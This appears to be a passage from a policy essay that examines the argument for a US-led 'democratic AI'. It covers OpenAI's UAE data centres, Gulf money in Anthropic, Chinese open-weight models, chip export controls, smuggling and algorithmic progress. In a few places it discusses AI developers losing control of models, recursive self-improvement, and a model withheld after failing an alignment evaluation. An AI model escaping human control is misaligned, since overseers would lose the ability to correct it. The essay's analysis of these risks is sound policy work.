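OpenAI turned its argument into a business programme in May 2025. Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI (2025) offered to help other governments build data centres, give their citizens a customised ChatGPT, and set up national funds for start-ups. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the company's American data-centre project. OpenAI wanted ten such projects to begin with. The announcement contains its fullest definition of democratic AI, which is AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples:

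* people are free to choose how they work with and direct AI;
* governments cannot use AI to amass control;
* a free market ensures competition.

It added that close partnership with the US government was the best way to advance all this. In an accompanying paper on security, OpenAI was more direct about the national interest. It listed its guiding principles as maintaining technological leadership, building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI also promised a risk review before each deployment, but most of the paper concerns theft, spying and physical security.

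A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) told Europeans that China was making progress with an "autocratic version of AI". In August, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented them as an incentive for "swing states" to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It also argued that the country whose models are most widely adopted sets the standards for others, repeating the "American rails" theme of OpenAI's submission to the White House that March.

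### Altman's warnings in 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He expected early versions of superintelligence within perhaps a couple of years. He said that some people would accept totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer, but that he would not.

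The warning is in tension with the 2024 op-ed. If AI leadership is decisive (premise 2), an American lead large enough to be safe from China also concentrates the technology in one country. Altman's answer is for the United States to lead but share the technology. In a July op-ed for the Financial Times, described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules.

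However, sharing access is different from sharing control. Whoever leads the forum would have a large say in deciding who has broken the rules, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June had already shown how quickly Washington can end access. In New Delhi, Altman himself said that a democratic future requires people to have agency and power as well as tools and wealth.

Loss of control remained a minor theme for most of this period. The New Delhi speech mentions "difficult technical alignment challenges" in one sentence, then turns to how society can protect itself against misuse, such as the design of new pathogens. In the July op-ed, Altman said the forum could guard against commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing. In September, as American and Chinese officials began a week of talks, OpenAI asked Washington to lead work on global technical standards that would cover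 recursive self-improvement, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

By October OpenAI's emphasis had changed. Altman told Politico that AI could go wrong through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. Huxiu, which published a Chinese digest of the interview, also reported that OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed an internal alignment evaluation. Delaying a release for that reason means taking premise 4 seriously, whereas OpenAI had taken the premise for granted in the texts that established the case for democratic AI.

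### Four meanings of "democratic"

People who call an AI system democratic may have any of these in mind:

* Origin: a company or laboratory in a democracy built it.
* Governance: voters, through their representatives and courts, can decide how companies build and use it, and can stop them.
* Values: its behaviour and its uses respect liberal principles such as free expression and individual rights.
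* Access: many people can use it, and no small group can keep it for itself.

OpenAI's 2025 definition is mostly about values and access. On governance, OpenAI says in the announcement that it would be excited to collaborate in future on "global democratic input". It brings in origin by adding that working with the US government is the best way to achieve the rest.

The China argument, if it succeeds, shows only that AI should originate in a democracy. But most of the appeal of premise 3 comes from governance and values. People would rather live under AI that courts can restrain and that does not report them to the police. They can want this without believing that an American lead would bring it about, so OpenAI also needs to show that AI built in the United States is likely to be better governed, more liberal and more widely shared than AI built in China. This is plausible, since American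 companies answer to courts and a free press in ways that Chinese companies do not. But it is only a tendency, and the hard cases show how often there are exceptions.

| Case | Origin | Governance | Values | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data centres in the United Arab Emirates | American models, Emirati state-linked partner | No, as far as local voters are concerned | Doubtful | Yes |
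| Gulf investment in Anthropic | Yes | Slightly weaker | Depends on the investor's influence | Little effect |
| A Chinese model with open weights | No | No | Depends on who runs it | Yes |
| A closed model from an American company | Yes | Only as far as the law reaches | Depends on the company | On the company's terms |

### Data centres in Abu Dhabi

The first partner in OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It said the UAE would become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, and that the site could serve up to half the world's population.

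The UAE has no political parties, free press or open elections, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gives it 18 points out of 100. OpenAI's local partner is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Intercept recounts reporting from 2019 and 2020 that tied G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the government allegedly used to spy on its users. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, which is hard to reconcile with choosing a partner controlled by a national security adviser.

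OpenAI's known work there is fairly mundane so far. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four more agreements that Altman signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Under one of them, OpenAI's models check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, beginning with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Even Amodei, who worries most about AI-powered repression, would probably not object to processing food import applications faster. But Abu Dhabi says it wants to become an "AI-native" government, which would use the technology for much more than that, and its residents can't vote on the limits.

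A better defence has little to do with democracy inside the UAE. In return for American chips, the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the Emirates were going to build data centres anyway, the United States is better off having them as a partner than as a customer of Huawei. OpenAI also says it approves everyone who gets access to its models. This is a sound enough argument for a strategic alliance, and democracies have often made such alliances with monarchies. It supports an American lead, and so it supports calling the AI "democratic" in the sense that it comes from a democracy. Calling the arrangement democratic in any stronger sense makes it harder for OpenAI to explain what is wrong with authoritarian AI.

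Building abroad also puts compute within range of other countries' missiles. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now plan to spread the 5-gigawatt campus that includes the OpenAI cluster across several sites, and may put some of it underground. A coalition that counts this compute towards its lead has to be able to defend it.

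### Gulf money in Anthropic

Anthropic at first refused investment from the Gulf on national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a message that the company would seek it after all. Wired obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei admitted that the decision would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but concluded that a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

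He conceded that the money would give an authoritarian government some soft power over Anthropic, The Intercept reports, but thought the benefit of the capital was very large. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and called them a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who did not understand the issues. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the security chief Sheikh Tahnoun, then joined Anthropic's funding rounds of February and May 2026. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so he has invested in three companies that are supposed to keep AI out of authoritarian hands.

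The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks if the question is who controls Anthropic's models. The stake is probably small, as The Intercept concedes, and a minority investor does not receive the model weights or decide what the company builds. If the money keeps Anthropic at the frontier and keeps that frontier in the United States, accepting it is consistent with wanting AI to originate in a democracy. An investor that profits from the American lead may also have a reason to protect it.

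The memo does more damage to the idea that values guide the enterprise even when following them means giving up money. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. A year later he accepted that an autocracy would gain some influence over one of the companies setting those terms. His reasoning also resembles premise 1. A company that competes at the frontier needs capital, and its competitors will take whatever it refuses, so refusing achieves little. Any company can reason this way about any compromise, and the argument contains no limit on which compromises to accept.

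Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who broadly supports chip controls on China, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments look more like a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy. A policymaker can set aside this judgement about motives and still ask for something concrete, such as a public limit on how much of a frontier company an authoritarian state may own.

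### Chinese models that anyone can run

Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, performed as well as the leading models and came with open weights, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own machines. A year earlier, OpenAI had praised its own open models for giving people the freedom to customise AI and for keeping the technology from being concentrated in a few hands. If access makes AI democratic, Kimi K3 is more democratic than ChatGPT, because OpenAI can withdraw ChatGPT.

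One reply is that a model reflects its makers' values, and a Chinese model might have learned to avoid subjects the Party dislikes. That is a fair concern for anyone who uses the model without changing it. But users can retrain a model with open weights, and a company in Brazil that has done so doesn't need Beijing's permission to keep using it. OpenAI's point about standards is a better reply. If a country gains influence by having the most widely used models, free Chinese models give China influence, whatever values they express. That argument is about power, and China could make it equally well against American models.

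American companies have not settled on a response. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open models, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI backed it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether the companies meant it. Amodei repeated his call for safety tests and tighter controls but did not support a blanket ban on open models.

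Once people have downloaded a model's open weights, nobody can recall them, so its maker can't correct every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous, whether because of how people use it or because of what it does on its own. Of the meanings of "democratic", access therefore conflicts most directly with the warnings about loss of control, and this applies equally to American and Chinese open models.

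### A company that nobody elected

Critics object more simply that building AI in a democracy does not make the decisions about it democratic. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the companies never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots, even while predicting that AI might take everyone's job or destroy the world. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noticed a version of the problem in the 2024 op-ed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes her pointing out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies taking it from the people who created it.

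Democracies do not normally hold a vote before a company releases a product, so the lack of one proves little. A more demanding test is whether elected institutions could restrain these companies if they chose to. OpenAI accepts that they should be able to. In its 2026 principles for national security work, it wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". The standfirst to Altman's July op-ed, reproduced in Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards*, left rule-making to citizens and their elected representatives. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI argued that more capable systems need stronger oversight, and that small teams with paper-era methods could not supervise systems working at machine speed.

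In practice, the United States is building its AI governance through executive power and corporate blueprints, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote", in the words of Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. At a Group of Seven summit in 2026, AI executives offered the governments a shared framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* compared the companies' position to that of sovereign powers, but recommended accepting the offer.

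The China argument makes this problem worse. If falling behind China would be a catastrophe, voters may regulate AI in many ways but must not slow it much, even though whether to slow it is the decision with the highest stakes. Altman has partly recognised this. Axios reported that he told the White House that government, not any one company, should hold the tools for slowing AI development.

In October, though, he told his staff that OpenAI could not risk giving up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate. The rivals he had in mind included Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. An American lead over China does not depend on OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, and AI would be no less democratic in origin if either company slowed down.

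### Spreading AI or withholding chips

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the threat, and both want other countries to use American AI, but they disagree about how freely to spread it. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* contrasts OpenAI's talk of spreading AI in order to win with Anthropic's talk of withholding the chips that make it possible.

Altman described the disagreement more harshly in the Politico interview. He said society should accept limited harms that it can understand in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom, but should not accept even one catastrophe. He supported tests and restrictions for frontier models, but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind them. He considered it unacceptable for a single laboratory in San Francisco to control the technology and hand out its benefits. This description of Anthropic comes from a competitor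 and omits that Amodei would give the government power to block models.

In New Delhi, Altman had defended shared control as a trade in which some things will go wrong but no single thing will go catastrophically wrong. That trade works when failures are small and separate. A hundred companies that each misuse AI in a minor way do less harm than one dictatorship that nobody can remove. The trade works badly for loss of control, where a single failure may be catastrophic. Suppose each developer of a sufficiently powerful model has a 5% chance of losing control of it. With one developer the risk is 5%, and with ten independent developers it is about 40%. Restricting only the most advanced models reduces this risk for a time. But models one or two generations behind keep improving too, so if today's most advanced models are dangerous, unrestricted models will soon be just as capable.

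Amodei's approach has the opposite weakness, because having fewer developers reduces the chances of an accident but gives those who remain more power. Altman is right that concentrated power remains dangerous even when the people in charge care about safety.

The two companies also differ on how much chip controls matter. Altman included export controls in his 2024 plan, and OpenAI consults the officials who enforce them about its foreign projects. Amodei's whole strategy is based on them. In October Altman objected to a policy that would benefit only Americans, and argued that blocking hardware could not solve the long-term problem because model weights can be sent over a network. He also said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best model.

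The point about weights is true but limited. A government that stole a model would save the cost of training it but would still need chips to run it, and many more to run millions of copies. Export controls would therefore slow that government even after the theft. But Anthropic also wants to close the loophole for foreign data centres, while OpenAI's programme depends on building large ones abroad. How safe this is depends on whether partners such as the UAE keep their promise to stay away from China and whether OpenAI can control who uses the machines.

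## Premise 1: China will build it anyway

Altman and Amodei disagree about how freely to spread American AI, but both believe that somebody else will build powerful AI if American companies do not. The China argument holds only if that somebody is China, which must want powerful AI, be able to build it, and keep to roughly the same schedule even if democracies held back. The evidence is strongest on China's ability to build it and weakest on what China would do if the United States slowed down.

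### What China wants

Chinese leaders have said since 2017 that they want to lead the world in AI. It is less clear whether they want powerful AI in Amodei's sense. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean artificial general intelligence or just general-purpose AI. Two years later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should be self-reliant in AI and emphasise applications.

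The AI+ initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, follows that emphasis. It aims to bring AI into research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative sets no date for AI that matches human experts.

The heads of Chinese laboratories sound more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was the ban on chips rather than money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and described superintelligence as the eventual goal.

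Observers disagree about how to interpret this. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them overtake American forces. It sees AI+ as a plan to use near-frontier models across the economy and the security services. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critique of American policy in the Cairo Review, counters that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. Its author thinks officials in Beijing know the American theory that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, but probably have not thought through its implications.

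These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but a civilian company can have military customers, as American AI companies do. Premise 1 also doesn't require a military motive, because a government that wants good AI in every factory will pay for better models, and companies that want AGI will use some of that money to pursue it.

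Beijing's behaviour gives mixed evidence of how urgently it wants advanced AI. In July 2025 Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, and China then restricted imports of it. That would be a strange choice for a government that expected the decisive technology within two years and was short of chips. But China's Ministry of State Security has made getting around controls on AI technology a national priority, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants both advanced AI and independence from American suppliers, and will sometimes give up speed for independence. This is enough to show that China will keep building, but not that it is racing towards powerful AI on the timetable that American companies expect for themselves.

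### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May, Anthropic estimated the gap to be at least several months. Kimi K3's performance in July suggests a smaller gap, at least among models the public can use.

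Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. In December Anthropic published scores for its internal models on its own index, which combines many capability tests. Fable 5.2, its best public model, scored 179.4. An internal model from September had already scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. By December, Anthropic's internal models had been ahead of its public ones for more than two months. Anyone comparing public models would miss this. Chinese laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, since Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best models to themselves.

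Some Chinese researchers doubt they will catch up soon. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

### The compute gap

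Lin's complaint fits the available figures, though they measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes the chips China makes itself. The gap in production is much larger and may widen. Huawei's output, less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

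Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American controls, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. Rhodium expects a sixfold American lead in 2027, which strict enforcement could double. Anthropic cites a similar estimate of an elevenfold American lead if Washington tightens its restrictions.

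| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | About 7 times | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | More than 25 times | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre and Huawei's at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | About 14 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute available in 2027 | 6 times, or 12 with strict enforcement | Rhodium Group |
| Compute available under tighter restrictions | About 11 times | Anthropic |

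China has trouble making more chips because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can train AI on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost.

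Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI found that the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even so, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a seventh of the compute, so either compute matters less than one would expect from these ratios or they make up for the shortfall in other ways.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

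Most of China's compute does not come from Huawei, and some of it is smuggled in. A front company in South-East Asia might order servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and pass them to brokers who sell them in China, where the sale is legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute and roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

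Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amounts they seem to handle. The estimates overlap, but both depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. The total is far lower if investigators catch 80% of the trade than if they catch 10%. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

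Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips in overseas data centres, which has been mostly legal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes a quarter of China's AI compute to such remote access, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so if a quarter of the total is rented and a third of the rest is smuggled, the two routes supply about half of the compute Chinese companies use. That is consistent with Rhodium Group's estimate that strict enforcement would double the gap, though Rhodium also assumes an end to some legal sales.

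Those legal sales are now large. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The same article says regulators have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, some of them to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Those chips have not necessarily been delivered, but the number approved is almost twice the roughly 466,000 individual chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

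Bonnie Jenkins, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that a government contradicts itself if it claims to be winning the race while selling its competitor the means to catch up.

Chinese laboratories can also copy abilities from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet describing distillation as a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it saves them from building their own sources of training data. Training on the copied answers still takes a good deal of compute, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder as well.

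### The remote-access rule and the Nvidia affair

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict the renting of compute in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department.

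The threshold is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance (the government's measure of chip power), or roughly 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count together. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved.

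It still leaves a gap, because it regulates the supply of chips and not their rental. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows whom the data centre serves, so it has little reason to find out. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. The act would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly.

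The rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, Alice Huang. She used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and leaked reports described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned, with Trump's encouragement. He later told Congress that he had not believed Alice Huang was an intelligence asset and had never given her sensitive information, and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

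For premise 1, the Megaspeed affair is mainly evidence about enforcement. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. Bessent and others wanted the department to act, but it then took months to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and did so only after the scandal broke. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown how many of the rest reached China.

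### Compute or algorithms

Chip controls work best if AI progress depends mainly on chips. Anthropic wrote in May that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute, and that talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant without enough of it. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described recent progress differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to a proposal from Pachocki about how to measure AI progress in order to slow it down. 机器之心 reports his main points:

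* Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same compute, has dominated the growth of capabilities in the past few years.
* Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.
* A developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in one training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.
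* Compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

By a rough calculation, export controls that leave China with a tenth of the world's AI compute can't stop a Chinese company from carrying out a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would finish the run in a little over three months. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could finish it in less than five days if they were all in one place.

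Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that compute is a weaker guide to frontier progress than outsiders think, and that rules covering only models above 10^26 operations would miss some capable ones, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and guessed that one of them used about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is still only three times the threshold.

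Anthropic's statements in May and December do not strictly contradict each other. The May paper covered more than a decade, while Kaplan was discussing only the past few years, and Anthropic already argued in May that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Its spending supports this. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Since Anthropic trains its models so cheaply, it must be using most of that compute for something else, such as experiments and serving customers.

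Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows the growth of capabilities. If the model is right, chip controls hold China back even when algorithms drive the gains. But they assume that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. That possibility is one of the main worries about recursive self-improvement, and it would make chip controls less effective.

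### How much lead chips can buy

Algorithmic progress also helps followers, because every year it takes less compute to build a model as good as last year's best. Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and warns that governments may eventually be unable to monitor all the relevant compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the factor at about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the MIRI paper objected that this result depends on a few models, among them Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

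These rates give a rough estimate of the lead a compute advantage provides. If a Chinese laboratory knows the same methods as an American one but has a sixth of the compute, it can match an American model once methods have become six times more efficient. The table gives the resulting delay for Rhodium Group's two estimates of the compute gap in 2027.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Delay with a sixfold gap | Delay with a twelvefold gap |
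|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 months | 27 months |
| 6 times | 12 months | 17 months |
| 16 times | 8 months | 11 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

Doubling the compute gap therefore lengthens the lead by between about two months and a little over seven, depending on how fast algorithms improve. At the slower rates, Anthropic's hope of a 12- to 24-month lead is realistic. At the rates MIRI found, even strict enforcement would produce a lead of less than 12 months. In January, Epoch AI measured a lead of about seven months. That is close to what a sixfold compute gap would produce if algorithmic progress were 16-fold a year, but slower progress combined with distillation would produce it too.

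The calculation assumes that both sides know the same methods, and Kaplan's statement affects the China argument most through this assumption. If American companies keep their best algorithms secret, the delay is longer, and much of the lead consists of knowledge rather than chips. A lead in knowledge is easier to lose, because one employee who changes jobs can take an idea along, while smuggling 100,000 chips requires warehouses and front companies. Anthropic's May proposals cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but they wouldn't stop employees from taking ideas to a new job.

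### Whether American progress pulls China forward

The evidence so far suggests that China can build powerful AI, though somewhat later than the United States. Premise 1 also requires that American restraint would do little to delay China, and Anthropic's complaints about distillation are evidence against that. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models, they would probably slow down if there were fewer new models to copy.

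*America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow the frontier everywhere, without a treaty, while American companies keep their lead. The essay calls this speculation and says that nobody has properly measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American laboratories now use, so they do more than copy.

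Besides giving followers answers to copy, the leader shows them what works, which saves them from pursuing the wrong ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not reveal how it had trained o1. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. If American developers slowed down, Chinese researchers would lose such hints, though they might eventually find the ideas themselves.

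Rivalry also influences China's AI development, though its effect is harder to measure. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in China. Two months later, China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI. The plan must have been in preparation before the match, but the investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The Cairo Review argues that American talk of an arms race is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that US export controls have pushed Huawei to rebuild China's whole chip supply chain. Anthropic counters that China's big programmes for chip independence began years before the controls. Both can be right, since Beijing already wanted domestic chips and the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy them.

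Much depends on the size of these effects. Suppose American models are seven months ahead and the United States halves its pace, so that each year it makes the progress that used to take six months.

* If Chinese progress is entirely independent, China still makes 12 months' worth a year and catches up in 14 months.
* If half of Chinese progress comes from following American work, and that half slows in proportion, China makes nine months' worth a year and catches up in two years and four months.
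* If all of it comes from following, China slows as much as the United States and never catches up.

Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. Both extremes are implausible, because Chinese laboratories have taken some things from American models and invented others. In the middle case, American restraint slows China noticeably, but China still catches up if the restraint lasts. The developers therefore usually state Premise 1 too strongly. Amodei wrote in January that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. They probably would, but more slowly, and a developer deciding how fast to build needs to know by how much.

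The influence of American models also depends on who can use them. A company that keeps its best models internal gives followers less to copy, even if its own research continues without slowing. The American lead over China might then grow while the public saw slower progress. That would help the United States stay ahead, but the company would be no less likely to lose control of its models.

### Protecting a lead without building faster

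Chip controls can preserve some of the lead that democracies would otherwise lose by slowing down. In the middle case above, China makes six months' worth of progress a year by itself and three by following. If stricter controls halved the progress it makes by itself, its total would fall to six months' worth a year, the same as the slower American pace, and the seven-month lead would last without democracies having to build faster. But the controls would have to be very effective, and Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress makes it less likely that halving China's compute would halve its progress.

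Rhodium Group describes the same logic as the case for the strictest controls. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of development, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. Amodei proposes much the same combination in his November essay, where he calls for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

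Huang and others who oppose tighter controls say that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Rhodium Group's projections give this objection some weight for the longer term. With strict enforcement, the twelvefold compute gap of 2027 widens to 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chipmaking develops slowly, but shrinks to five times if it develops well. With looser controls that let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the 2030 gap is five times if Chinese chipmaking develops slowly and three times if it develops well. Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both cases, but by 2030 China's progress in chipmaking affects the gap at least as much as American rules do. Rhodium does not expect Washington to commit fully to either approach. It thinks the United States will most likely leave some routes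 open for fear of Chinese retaliation, while Beijing keeps building its own industry anyway.

If the chip gap is widest in the next few years, a slowdown now would give up less of the American lead than one in the 2030s, provided Washington enforces its rules. Supporters of the China argument seldom mention this, and usually treat the present advantage as a reason to hurry before it disappears.

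## Premise 2: The country that leads in AI gains decisive power

Supporters of the China argument want to move quickly because they think a lead in AI could permanently settle the balance of power. The usual term for such a lead, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world.

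Most military advantages are far from decisive. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe in those years and built its own bomb. The American monopoly was a useful but temporary edge. An AI lead could likewise bring better weapons and faster research without letting one country dictate to the rest. Democracies have good reason to want even a temporary edge, but gaining one would be a poor reason to accept a large risk of losing control of AI. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won depends on AI giving the winner decisive power.

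### From a better model to a stronger country

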